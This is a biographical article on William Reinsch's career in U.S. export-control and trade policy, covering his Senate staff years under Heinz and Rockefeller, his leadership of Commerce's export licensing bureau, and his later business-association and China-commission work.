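# William Reinsch's career in U.S. trade policy and export controls

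## Senate staff work and Cold War export controls

William A. Reinsch is an American trade policy specialist who has worked in the field since the 1970s as a Senate aide, a government official, the head of a business association and a think-tank scholar. Much of his work has concerned export controls, which are rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or technology abroad or require a government license to do so. He holds two degrees in international relations from Johns Hopkins University, and he taught school in Maryland before going to work in Congress.

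He retired from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on March 29, 2026 (*A Summit of Equals*, 2026), but still writes his column there.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1973–1976 | Legislative assistant to Representatives Richard Ottinger and Gilbert Gude |
| 1977–1991 | Chief legislative assistant to Senator John Heinz, Republican of Pennsylvania |
| 1991–1993 | Senior legislative assistant to Senator Jay Rockefeller, Democrat of West Virginia |
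| 1994–2001 | Under Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration |
| 2001–2016 | President of the National Foreign Trade Council, an association of companies that trade abroad |
| 2001–2016 | Member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress |
| 2017–2026 | Scholl Chair in International Business, CSIS |
| Since March 2026 | Non-resident senior adviser and Scholl Chair emeritus, CSIS |

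### How export licensing works

The State Department licenses exports of weapons. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items, meaning products and technology with both civilian and military uses, and these have been Reinsch's main subject. *The Department of Defense's Role in Free-World Export Licensing*, a 1988 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, reports that in the 1980s nearly every export to countries other than Canada needed a license of some kind. Most goods went out under a "general license", a standing permission that required no application or document. For sensitive goods or destinations, the exporter needed a "validated license". The exporter had to tell Commerce what the item was, what it cost, who would receive it and what it was for, and could not ship it until Commerce approved. Firms with regular foreign customers could get a distribution license, a bulk version that covered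 repeated shipments to a distributor Commerce had vetted.

The Commerce Department issued export licenses, but it did not always decide alone. The Defense Department reviewed exports to the Soviet bloc, and from 1981 it claimed a right to review exports to friendly countries too, since a buyer there might ship the goods onward. By agreement, Commerce sent Defense a summary of each application in certain categories. Defense had a week to ask for the full file and then 22 days to make a recommendation, though the count paused whenever it asked for more documents. Disputes went to a committee of senior officials and, if they deadlocked, to the president. A Commerce official told Congress in 1985 that the Pentagon's review added twenty days on average.

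Dual-use items are hard to classify because their military value depends partly on who buys them. Heinz, who was Reinsch's employer, and Stephen Bryen, who ran the Pentagon's technology security office, argued over several such cases in a debate at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank (Heinz and Bryen, 1987, *U.S. Export Policy and National Security*). Bryen said that an American firm had sold millions of dollars' worth of graphics workstations to a West German customer who did business from an apartment. The customer then shipped them toward the Soviet bloc, described as burglar alarm systems, and Bryen's office believed that Soviet engineers wanted them for designing military circuits. A legitimate electronics firm could have bought the same machines for its own design work. A licensing officer therefore has to judge both who will receive an item (the end user) and what they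 will do with it (the end use).

The other lasting difficulty is that the United States is seldom the only supplier. In 1949 it and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, an informal body in Paris that agreed on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. The United States also kept unilateral controls on many other items. These cost little while American firms had a near-monopoly on advanced technology. By the 1980s they had lost it, and the debate centered on "foreign availability", meaning whether a buyer refused by one country can get a comparable product from another.

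The gas pipeline sanctions of 1982 showed how a unilateral control could go wrong. After the crackdown in Poland, the Reagan administration barred sales of pipeline equipment to the Soviet Union and tried to bind foreign firms that used American technology. Hirsch (1987), in *Export Control Policy*, recounts that the British government told one such firm to ignore the ban, and the firm shipped the equipment. Caterpillar's share of the Soviet market fell from 85 percent in 1978 to roughly 15 percent in 1984, and Komatsu of Japan gained most of what it lost. The 1982 ban lasted less than a year, so it cannot explain the whole decline. Licensing delays also contributed.

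### Fourteen years with Heinz

As far as the record shows, none of Reinsch's House jobs, including a stint as acting staff director of the Environmental Study Conference, was a trade post. His documented trade work begins in 1977 with Heinz, a liberal Republican. Frank Gannon, Heinz's chief of staff from 1979 to 1981, recalled in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016) that Heinz cared about trade because of Pennsylvania's industries and jobs. Gannon also said that Heinz influenced legislation mostly through amendments, since Republicans were usually in the minority.

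Heinz was chairman or senior Republican of the Banking Committee's international finance subcommittee, which handled export controls, and he sat on the Finance Committee's trade subcommittee. Reinsch staffed him on both. According to his official biography, Reinsch took part in five revisions of the Export Administration Act (EAA), the law on dual-use exports, and worked on four major trade bills. Nobody has documented which clauses he drafted or which positions he persuaded Heinz to take or drop, and the speeches and amendments are in Heinz's name.

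By his own account, Reinsch spent 17 years managing the Congressional Steel Caucus, a group of members who look after the steel industry, first for Heinz and then for Rockefeller. In *Animal Farm Redux* (Reinsch, 2021), he credits both senators with notable victories but concedes that they did not stop the industry's decline. Steel employment fell from 398,829 in 1980 to 83,170 in 2020. Much of the fall came from higher productivity, as the labor needed for a ton of steel dropped from 10.1 hours to 1.5 by 2017. But he also holds that lasting harm came from subsidized imports and from dumped ones, which are sold at unfairly low prices.

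In his 2018 column *Aren't We All Free Traders?*, Reinsch recalled telling audiences that the Senate had no protectionists. Every senator, including Heinz, claimed to want free trade, but they disagreed about how to achieve it. Some would cut U.S. barriers unilaterally, some preferred to negotiate, and some belonged to what he called the "bludgeon them into submission" school, which used tough defensive measures to force concessions, chiefly from Japan. Then Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina announced on the floor that he was a protectionist, and Reinsch changed his count to ninety-nine free traders and one protectionist. Reinsch did not say which group Heinz belonged to, but Heinz seems closest to the third group, since he was known for his command of antidumping law and would soon sponsor an import ban on a Japanese company.

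### What Congress changed, 1977 to 1985

The EAA dated from 1969, when Congress replaced a stricter Cold War statute with one that tried to balance security against trade. Reinsch's official biography does not list the five revisions he worked on. Congress substantially changed the law in 1977, 1979, 1985 and 1988, all during his time with Heinz. The fifth revision is uncertain because Congress also passed several short extensions.

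In 1977 Congress set tighter deadlines for license decisions and told the executive branch to lift controls on items available from foreign suppliers in similar quality and significant quantities. Congress went further in the 1979 act, adopting a Pentagon task force's advice to worry less about finished products and more about know-how, key equipment and whole factories, as Wallerstein and Snyder (1991) explain in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*. The act required the Defense Department to identify militarily critical technologies so that Commerce could lift controls on the rest. Don Bonker, the Washington State Democrat who led the House reformers, complained in *The Politics of East-West Trade* (1987) that the resulting list covered nearly every modern industrial process.

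The 1985 revision followed two years of deadlock. The old act lapsed in 1983, and temporary laws and emergency orders replaced it while Congress argued. The Senate wanted to write the Pentagon's review of exports to friendly countries into law, and the House refused. President Reagan ended the deadlock in January 1985 with a directive that let the Pentagon review exports to fifteen destinations. Heinz said that the president had "effectively preempted the question" and defended the president's legal authority to do so. Hirsch counts Heinz among the Senate's hardliners in this period, alongside Jake Garn of Utah, the Banking Committee's chairman.

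Yet the act that passed also loosened controls. It ended licenses for some low-technology exports to CoCom countries and protected existing contracts from new foreign policy controls. If an item was freely available overseas, the government had to drop its own control unless it could persuade the foreign supplier to restrict the item within 18 months. The act also created the post of Under Secretary for Export Administration, which Reinsch would take nine years later.

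His four trade bills are also unlisted. The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 is almost certainly one of them. The others likely include the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which put the results of the Tokyo Round of world trade talks into U.S. law, and the Trade and Tariff Act of 1984, which included powers to enforce limits on steel imports.

### The Academy report and the Toshiba case

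Early in 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Lew Allen, a retired general, published *Balancing the National Interest*. The report estimated that export controls had cost the economy $9.3 billion in 1985, and it attributed 188,000 lost jobs to the lost exports alone. Including wider effects, it put the loss in national output at $17.1 billion. Hirsch's article reproduces the breakdown of the $9.3 billion. Most of it, $5.9 billion, was lost sales to other Western countries, while lost sales to the East were $1.4 billion.

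The panel wanted a shorter control list, a stronger CoCom, almost no unilateral security controls and a smaller role for the Pentagon in individual licenses. Richard Perle, the Pentagon's leading advocate of strict controls, called the estimate of losses "complete rubbish". He also complained, more fairly, that the panel had not weighed costs against benefits. An estimate of lost sales does not measure the value of denying the Soviet military a technology, or how much more the United States would have to spend on defense if the Soviets got it. Still, the breakdown of losses was evidence against the existing system, because so much of the cost came from controls on exports to countries that were supposed to be enforcing the same rules.

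Export control reform had momentum for about two months before news broke that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, had sold the Soviet Union advanced machines for milling submarine propellers, with software from Kongsberg, Norway's state-owned arms maker. Better propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. The sale broke CoCom's rules and the laws of Japan and Norway, but it involved no American license, and a tighter U.S. control list would not have stopped it. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn.

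Heinz and Garn offered an amendment that required import bans of two to five years on companies that violated CoCom controls. The Senate passed it 92 to 5 according to the Los Angeles Times (1987), or 95 to 2 according to Hirsch. The administration objected that the real fault lay in weak national control systems, which allied governments had to fix. IBM, Xerox and other large American companies also lobbied against the sanctions because Toshiba had become so important to the U.S. electronics industry.

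In the debate with Bryen that July, Heinz defended both the sanctions and a shorter control list. The Senate bill would end individual licensing of lower-level goods for reliable allied countries, up to the level of technology that the United States already sold to China. That would eliminate 25,000 to 30,000 licenses a year, about a quarter of the total. Heinz's example was the IBM AT, an office computer sold in Belgium at the local equivalent of Sears. A Soviet buyer who could not get one there could buy an equally good Japanese NEC. Heinz argued that trying to control such products made allies doubt that the United States was serious about the technologies that mattered.

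Bryen answered that the allies could not do the policing, since Norway had six licensing officials and Japan ten. Under a distribution license the American exporter at least had to check its customers, and under the Senate bill, he said, the workstations would have gone straight to the man in the apartment. But they had reached him under a distribution license anyway. The old system did leave a company to hold responsible afterward, though Bryen admitted that officials were still debating whether they could prosecute. His stronger argument was that Soviet agencies wanted particular American models, for which they already had software, so a Japanese equivalent was not always a full substitute. When Heinz pressed him to name a technology in the disputed range that was not widely available in CoCom countries outside the United States, he had no example ready.

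Philip Hughes, a State Department official in the audience, asked whether it made sense to trust the allies with more while threatening their companies. Governments might avoid clear commitments if a breach could bring sanctions. Heinz saw no contradiction. He would ask allies to control fewer items and hold them to it, and he thought leaving a case like Toshiba unpunished would be worse.

The trade bill took another year. Reagan vetoed one version and signed its successor in August 1988. For three years, the new law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading and barred their parent companies from U.S. government contracts, with exceptions. It also provided for sanctions on future violators, ended some license requirements for trade within CoCom, called for a shorter control list and gave more weight to foreign availability. The House failed to end the Pentagon's review of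 exports to friendly countries, but the Pentagon got less time to carry it out.

Wallerstein and Snyder conclude that the Toshiba affair ended any serious prospect of liberalization under Reagan. The text of the 1988 law only partly supports this, and it comes fairly close to what Heinz had argued for. Their conclusion fits the executive branch better. Congress had ordered officials to consider foreign availability in 1977, 1979 and 1985, but by Bonker's count only a handful of products had come off the control list on those grounds in eight years.

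### With Rockefeller, 1991–1993

Heinz died in a plane crash in April 1991, and Reinsch went to work for Rockefeller, a Democrat whose state also had steel mills to protect. He handled trade, international economic policy, foreign affairs and defense, and supported Rockefeller's work on the Finance Committee and the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee. Apart from the Steel Caucus, little in the public record connects him with particular measures in these two years. In January 1994, President Clinton nominated him to run export controls at the Commerce Department. The Senate confirmed him in May, three months before the EAA expired.

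## Export controls at the Commerce Department, 1994–2001

Reinsch succeeded Dennis Kloske, who had resigned. The Banking Committee questioned him on February 28, 1994, and the U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (1994) set the floor debate for May 2. The post put him in charge of the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BXA licensed dual-use exports, investigated violations and helped former Soviet states write export control laws. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, BXA also had to collect data from about 2,000 private plants and arrange international inspections of them.

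Late in the Cold War, about $100 billion of exports a year needed a license, but in 1996 Commerce licensed only $4.9 billion. Senator Thad Cochran, a Mississippi Republican, gave these figures at a June 1997 hearing, published as the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls* (1997). Reinsch told him that the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) now handled fewer than 9,000 licenses a year.

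### Controls without a statute

The Export Administration Act expired on August 20, 1994. President Clinton had declared a national emergency the day before, and he kept the export rules in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate commerce during an emergency. Reinsch (1997), in *The Future of the Export Administration Act*, told a House subcommittee that this arrangement worked but had gaps. Fines were lower than under the old act, and some companies might treat them as a cost of doing business. Agents of the Bureau of Export Administration lost their power to make arrests, carry out searches and carry firearms, so they had to become special deputy U.S. marshals. The emergency law also did not explicitly keep license applications confidential. Reinsch predicted legal challenges over confidentiality, and by April 2000 the department was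 defending two lawsuits from people who wanted the records.

In February 1994 the Clinton administration sent Congress a bill to replace the Export Administration Act of 1979. The bill favored multilateral controls, made unilateral ones harder to justify and raised penalties. The House passed a similar bill in 1996, which Reinsch mostly liked, but the Senate did not act on it. A 1999 Senate bill also stalled, and in November 2000 Congress settled for extending the 1979 act until August 2001. Reinsch had said in 1997 that renewing the act would be "not much better" than using emergency powers, because it was still based on CoCom, which no longer existed.

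### The new license review

BXA rewrote its regulations, for the first time in over forty years, to make them easier to follow. The new rules included a "catch-all" provision that required a license for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knew it might go to a weapons project. They also barred Americans from assisting such projects even when no American goods were involved. A Long Island man pleaded guilty to violating this ban by brokering a sale of Chinese rocket fuel ingredients to Iraq.

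The larger change was in who reviewed licenses. *Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) gave the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the right to review any application Commerce received. Commerce had nine days to send an application out, and each agency then had 30 days to recommend approval or denial. An agency that wanted a denial had to cite its legal grounds, and one that did not reply in time was taken to consent. If the agencies disagreed, the Commerce-appointed chair of an operating committee decided. An agency that objected could appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. The process had to end within 90 days, not counting time spent on such things as checks on a foreign buyer.

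The interagency review of export license applications went further than the Pentagon review that Congress had fought over in the 1980s, and in return Commerce got deadlines for the process. Reinsch reported in 1997 that the agencies agreed at the working level on about 96 percent of applications, and that no dispute had gone above the assistant secretaries.

Government auditors found a weakness at an earlier step, when Commerce classifies products. Before applying for a license, a company can ask Commerce how to classify its product, and the answer may determine whether it needs one. Inspectors general from several departments reported in June 1999 that Commerce had received thousands of these requests in three years and had sent 12 to the Pentagon. The requests it did not send included ones for a rugged encrypted radio and an antenna that the Pentagon considered military equipment. The Commerce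 Department's inspector general also found that the chair who settled disputes had felt pressure from management to rule for Commerce, which Commerce officials denied. Senator John McCain raised both findings at an April 2000 hearing, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 1712, Export Administration Act of 1999* (2003). Reinsch's testimony again stressed how often the agencies agreed. This partly answered the charge of bias but did not address the classification problem, because the other agencies could not object to requests they had not seen.

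### High-performance computers

Officials ranked computers by MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which they calculated from a machine's design. In 1992 they treated a machine of 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. Reinsch told Cochran that by 1997 stores such as Radio Shack were selling faster personal computers for less than $2,000.

In October 1995 Clinton announced a new system that sorted countries into four tiers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put it into effect. The administration raised the system's limits in July 1999.

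| Tier | Main members in 1996 | License required from 1996 | Limits announced in July 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia | Never, but exporters kept records | Same; Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Brazil join |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, much of Southeast Asia, parts of Central Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Above 20,000 |
| 3 | China, India, Pakistan, the former Soviet Union, most of the Middle East | Above 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian | Above 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian |
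| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Above 6, in effect an embargo | No change announced |

The rules for selling a 6,000-MTOPS server to a civilian university in China changed several times. Under President George H. W. Bush, an American company needed a license to sell anything above 12.5 MTOPS. From 1996 it needed no license for this server, though it had to keep a record and judge for itself that the buyer was civilian. In late 1997 Congress required ten days' notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries such as China, giving officials a chance to object. The 1999 decision raised the notice level to 6,500 MTOPS, but Congress had also imposed a six-month wait, so the company could not ship the server without advance notice until early 2000. A 10,000-MTOPS machine for the same university needed a license until July 1999 and only advance notice after that.

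Cochran thought the 1995 policy had already failed. American companies had sold 46 high-performance computers to China, including one from Silicon Graphics to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which had worked on a missile that could reach the United States. Five more had gone to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. Reinsch said he had no evidence that anyone had used the Chinese machines for nuclear weapons work. He was highly confident about all but two buyers, which his staff were still examining.

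The Russian sales were harder to defend because a few months earlier the government had declined to approve applications to send similar machines to the same laboratories. Silicon Graphics and IBM computers then reached them without licenses. Reinsch considered this a matter for prosecutors, since the sales appeared to break the rules, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine. But the policy also mattered, because the new limit relied on exporters to recognize a military customer, whereas the old one had required a license for any such sale, whoever the buyer was. The government had given exporters little help. By June 1997 it had published the names of just two suspect organizations, one in Israel and one in India. These were the first entries on the Entity List, which names organizations to which exports of specified items need a license. Reinsch said that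 he and his Pentagon counterpart, Mitchel Wallerstein, had long wanted to publish more names, but that other officials worried about exposing intelligence sources.

Cochran also cited the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, who had found that only the United States and Japan made computers above 3,500 MTOPS. Reinsch admitted that he could not convincingly dispute this, but said it missed the point. A buyer could add processors to an existing machine or link many small ones. Forty Pentium computers would together reach 6,000 or 7,000 MTOPS, so complete control would mean licensing ordinary office computers. He said that if he were the Chinese, he would set up a front company in the United States, buy a computer there and send the results home.

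GAO was counting finished machines and Reinsch was counting computing power, so both could be right. The important question was whether weapons software would run as well on a cluster of small computers as on one large one. In 1999 a House committee on China, led by Representative Christopher Cox, called for tests to find out. When a reporter asked about the tests at the announcement of the new limits, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre did not know whether anyone was doing them, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999).

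Hamre had other reasons for loosening the controls. Engineers had designed the Stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine, and he saw no realistic way to track products that sold by the hundred thousand. But Wallerstein had testified in 1997 that the Pentagon's own sensitive applications clustered around 10,000 MTOPS and above 20,000, and the new civilian limit for China exceeded 10,000. Hamre also doubted that the distinction between civilian and military buyers would last. The administration dropped it in 2000, and in January 2001 it set a single limit of 85,000 MTOPS for tier 3.

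Checking on machines after delivery was also difficult. In 1998, after 15 years of negotiation, China agreed to visits by American officials, but the visits stopped the next year when U.S. aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. When a witness claimed in April 2000 that Commerce had made only one such visit in China, Reinsch said it had made 60.

### Encryption

Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed encryption as a munition. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994), issued shortly before Reinsch took office, justified this on the grounds that the codes that protect business secrets can also hide the plans of terrorists and drug dealers. The administration wanted industry to adopt Clipper, a chip that scrambled telephone calls while government agencies held the means to unscramble them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accused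 the White House in *Admin. names escrow agents, no compromise on Clipper* (1994) of pursuing a Cold War security policy that harmed the public.

On December 30, 1996, BXA issued rules that moved commercial encryption to its own control list. The government favored "key recovery" products, for which someone other than the user keeps a spare key that the police could obtain. For two years, as Reinsch explained in a September 1997 article, companies could also get approval to export products without key recovery that used keys of up to 56 bits, but only if they committed to building and selling key-recovery products. A firm could sell a 56-bit e-mail program in Germany, for example, only if it promised to develop another version that many German customers would have reason to distrust. The Justice Department, which wanted access for the police, joined the license review.

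Reinsch presented the move as recognizing that encryption had become a commercial technology. But the same article contained a good argument against the remaining controls. He wrote that Americans "fool ourselves if we think traditional export controls can stop this spread" of technology through the internet and modems. He argued that the government should concentrate on "choke-point technologies", which weapons require and which few producers make or few civilians need. Encryption software had many producers and mostly civilian users, and anyone could send it over a telephone line.

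In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days, and the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 BXA began letting companies export encryption of any strength, after one technical review, to private buyers everywhere except the seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism.

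### Satellites launched in China

The Reagan administration first allowed China to launch American-made satellites in 1988 because American rockets could not meet demand. The rockets were a greater worry than the satellites because a rocket that puts a satellite into orbit is much like a long-range missile. An American engineer who explains why a launch failed may therefore help China build better missiles.

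The State Department licensed all communications satellites as munitions until the end of the Bush administration, which moved about half of them to Commerce. Nine technical features determined which department handled a satellite. In his fullest defense of the policy, USINFO's *Reinsch 9/17 Remarks on Satellite Export Controls*, Reinsch argued that these features no longer separated military from civilian designs. Mobile phone networks, for instance, had come to need large antennas. Two identical satellites could fall under different departments because one flew in a higher orbit and covered more ground.

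In 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher, with support from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, agreed to transfer licensing of only some commercial satellites to Commerce. Reinsch's department wanted all of them and appealed to the president. A second review ended in agreement after the other agencies won stronger safeguards. Clinton (1996) told Congress that the agencies would make the first decision on each satellite license by majority vote, so that the committee chair could not decide alone. Commerce also gave up the right to release satellites from control on the grounds that similar ones were available abroad.

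In April 1998 the New York Times reported that two manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, might have given China information that could improve its rockets. Cochran held hearings that summer, published as the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Adequacy of Commerce Department Satellite Export Controls* (1999). Senator Susan Collins of Maine argued that the transfer of satellite licensing to Commerce had weakened control. She said that Congress no longer got 30 days to object to a sale, and that some sanctions on countries that spread missile parts no longer applied. She also said that components that were munitions on their own were exempt from munitions rules once inside a satellite, and that launches did not always have to include Pentagon monitors and a plan for protecting technology.

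Reinsch answered that State and Defense had approved every satellite license Commerce issued. The licenses required a monitor at technical meetings and at the launch, a sealed container for the satellite, and a separate State Department license before anyone discussed a failed launch with the Chinese. He reminded the senators that Congress had voted to transfer satellite licensing to Commerce, and that 79 senators, including Cochran, had urged Bush in 1990 to sign the bill. On sanctions, he largely conceded Collins's point. Penalties for spreading missile parts did not normally apply to commercial satellites, but he believed Congress had meant them to be milder than penalties for spreading whole missiles.

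Reinsch's account of one case changed over the summer. After a Chinese rocket carrying the APSTAR II satellite failed in 1995, Hughes wrote an analysis for the satellite's insurers. The analysis, which Commerce had cleared, later went to the Chinese launch company. In June Reinsch said that it contained only information the original license allowed. In September he repeated that the release posed no risk, but added that an internal review had found Commerce should have sent the analysis to the State Department first. The episode supports the critics' view that Commerce officials should not have judged rocket data by themselves, though it came before the 1996 safeguards and so does not show that they failed.

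Reinsch warned that closing off Chinese launches would hurt the satellite industry. The industry had $1.7 billion in contracts for such launches, supporting 8,000 American jobs, and the companies that built commercial satellites also built military ones. Congress was not persuaded, and a defense law enacted in October 1998 returned all commercial communications satellites to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999.

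### China and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The computer and satellite disputes turned partly on whether to treat China as the West had treated the Soviet Union. Reinsch told Cochran in 1997 that the administration rejected the view of China as "an enemy that must be contained". In testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee the following April, titled *Commerce Under Sec. Reinsch on China Export Controls*, Reinsch (1998) argued that Cold War controls aimed at the Soviet Union did not fit the more complex case of China. Washington and its main trading partners had once coordinated their high-tech trade with China, but some allies no longer seemed to see it as a strategic concern. As a result, some American controls had become unilateral and did little to keep advanced technology from China. He added that trade might help make China more open, and that treating the country as an enemy could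 make it hostile.

Reinsch denied that this meant lax licensing. Commerce received 849 applications for China in 1997 and approved 80 percent, a lower rate than for Russia. Those applications took an average of 54 days, against 29 for all countries. The United States also denied controlled dual-use technology to the Chinese military and police. Senator Fred Thompson of Tennessee replied at the satellite hearings that China was still supplying missile and weapons technology to hostile countries, and that export policy had to reflect this. The administration admitted that China's record was mixed but hoped that trade would improve it. Reinsch later concluded that the policy of this period had run its course.

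By 2000 Reinsch was putting more emphasis on the Pentagon's own needs. The military bought much of its computing technology from civilian companies, and those companies made over half their sales abroad. He summed up the argument as "Exports equal healthy high-tech companies equal a strong defense." This was a good reason not to seriously damage the industry, though it did not show how much the industry depended on any particular buyer in China.

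The weakness of multilateral controls was central to Reinsch's case. CoCom, under which one government could veto another's export, ended in 1994. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods but lets each government decide for itself what to export. It had 33 founding members, including Russia and Ukraine. In 1997 Reinsch expected its discipline to grow with practice, but he was less hopeful by April 2000, after a few members had blocked most attempts to strengthen it. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, Reinsch (2000) told senators that its control list came largely from CoCom and was out of date, and that any change needed the consent of every member.

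The arrangement did not target China, so America's partners approved exports there more readily than the United States did. The United States had recently approved two sales to China of five-axis machine tools, which can cut complex shapes, while its partners had approved more than twenty. Japan, the Netherlands and Germany had told Washington that they would sell China chipmaking equipment even if the Americans would not. Japan approved a joint venture for a Chinese chip plant, Project 909, before Washington had finished debating whether to let American companies apply for a license.

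Some in Congress wanted the veto back. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas had argued, in an exchange in USINFO's *Nominee Daley's Answers on Export-Control Issues*, that no existing regime worked as well as CoCom. Reinsch called the hope of restoring the veto "the myth of COCOM". He said the allies would never accept one because they expected Washington to use it to enforce American sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran. He added that Washington would not want Russia to rule on American arms sales in Asia and the Middle East. He proposed a shorter list of items that were both militarily critical and possible to control, wider use of catch-all rules and a continued effort to bring China into the regimes.

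## The National Foreign Trade Council and the China commission, 2001–2016

In March 2001 Reinsch left the Commerce Department, where he had run the export licensing system for seven years. On April 2 he became president of the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), a business association representing the kind of companies that applied for those licenses. The NFTC dates from 1914 and had offices in New York and Washington. Counts of its membership ranged from 300 to just over 500 companies.

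Besides his work on export controls, Reinsch led the council's work on open markets and international tax, according to *William A. Reinsch*, a profile from the technology policy think tank ITIF. He also led its support for the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, and the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, which insured American investments in poorer countries. Another of his coalitions dealt with the Foreign Sales Corporation, a tax break for exporters that the World Trade Organization (WTO) had ruled an illegal subsidy. Later he campaigned for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries.

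### The case against unilateral sanctions

The NFTC also hosted USA Engage, a coalition of businesses, farm groups and trade associations that Reinsch helped lead. The coalition had campaigned since 1997 against unilateral sanctions, which are economic penalties that one country imposes without its allies. Reinsch explained much of his reasoning in a dissent printed in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2002 Annual Report to Congress*.

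His first claim was that unilateral sanctions have the same foreign availability problem as unilateral export controls. European and Asian competitors take over the sales, so American companies lose business for a foreign policy that does not work. He also believed that American companies bring free-market principles and democratic values with them, so driving them out removes an influence for reform. He expected commercial engagement to eventually make China more democratic.

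Reinsch's Wikipedia entry gives the Syria Accountability Act as an example of the unilateral approach he opposed. The act, which became law in December 2003, required the president to stop sales of weapons and dual-use items to Syria and to impose at least two of six other penalties until Syria ended its support for terrorist groups and withdrew its troops from Lebanon. One of the six was a ban on American exports other than food and medicine. Syria fits Reinsch's first claim well, since it bought little from the United States and could do without those goods. But for the same reason, the act cost American exporters little. Syria left Lebanon in April 2005, after the assassination of Rafik Hariri, a former Lebanese prime minister, had led to mass protests and wider international pressure, so it is hard to credit the American sanctions with the withdrawal.

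Reinsch did not soften his view. In 2013 he called the American sanctions system "particularly pernicious for legal, foreign policy, and practical reasons."

Other members of the China commission wanted to stop Chinese companies from supplying missile and nuclear technology to hostile countries, and they thought diplomacy had failed. C. Richard D'Amato, the commission's chairman, told the Washington Post, "Quite clearly, jawboning does not work in this area" (Kessler 2002, *Panel*). In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2004 Report to Congress* (2004), the commissioners argued that the United States had leverage over China that might last only another decade. China had sent 35 percent of its exports to the American market in 2003. In the commission's *2005 Report to Congress* (2005), the majority asked Congress to let the president restrict imports and close American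 capital markets to governments that spread such weapons. It also wanted to penalize parent companies for what their subsidiaries sold, whether or not the parent knew.

These proposals partly avoid Reinsch's first objection. A Chinese company that cannot buy an American machine may be able to buy a German one, but it cannot easily find another customer as large as the United States. Reinsch had already replied to the 2004 version in a separate statement. He wrote that the president had all the authority he needed and that sanctions had a "uniformly poor record", though he cited no cases. He also thought his colleagues greatly overestimated what the United States could make China do by acting alone.

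In 2002 Arthur Waldron, a historian on the commission, proposed barring foreign firms that helped China's military from U.S. government contracts. In 2004, when the commission recommended retaliating against arms suppliers, Reinsch warned that this could damage defense cooperation with NATO allies if the European Union lifted its arms embargo on China. Heinz had sponsored a similar penalty after the Toshiba affair, but Toshiba Machine had broken a rule its own government accepted, while European companies might have been selling legally.

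### Proposals for export control reform

On April 24, 2008, Reinsch testified about export controls to a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. According to a summary from the NFTC (2008), he started from the premise that selling a controlled item is at once a foreign policy, security and commercial decision. Different agencies are responsible for each aspect, and he thought all of them deserved a say, but getting them to cooperate had been the system's weak point for years.

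Reinsch complained of delay, uncertainty, repeated licensing and outdated lists. For example, a company that makes a sensor originally designed for a military aircraft may have to wait while agencies disagree over whether it is a weapon, licensed by the State Department, or a dual-use item, licensed by Commerce. The company then waits again for the license, and it may need more than one if the sensor counts as a weapon. If the sensor counts as a dual-use item, it may be on the list only because nobody has updated it. Meanwhile, a European or Japanese competitor without the same restriction can make the sale.

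Reinsch supported a package of administrative changes from the Coalition on Security and Competitiveness, a group of trade associations that included the NFTC, but thought the system needed more. He wanted to merge the State and Commerce processes into one, in which each agency would keep the role it had in dual-use licensing. This would, in effect, have extended the kind of interagency review he had overseen at Commerce to weapons. He said that more money would help, but that without deeper changes it would "simply allow more people to be inefficient."

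President Obama ordered a review of export controls in August 2009. The next year his administration proposed a single control list, licensing agency, enforcement coordination center and computer system. The licensing agency resembled Reinsch's merged system, but it needed legislation that Congress never passed, so licensing remained divided between State and Commerce. The administration did set up the enforcement center and revise the outdated lists. Starting in October 2013, it moved many less sensitive military parts from State's list to Commerce's. It moved most commercial satellites in 2014, after Congress lifted the 1998 requirement that State license them, but exporting them to China remained banned.

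### A seat on the China commission

Congress created the U.S.-China Security Review Commission in October 2000, soon after it granted China permanent normal trade relations, and added "Economic" to the commission's name in 2003. The commission reports to Congress each year on how trade with China affects national security and recommends legislation. Each party's leader in each chamber chooses three of the twelve members.

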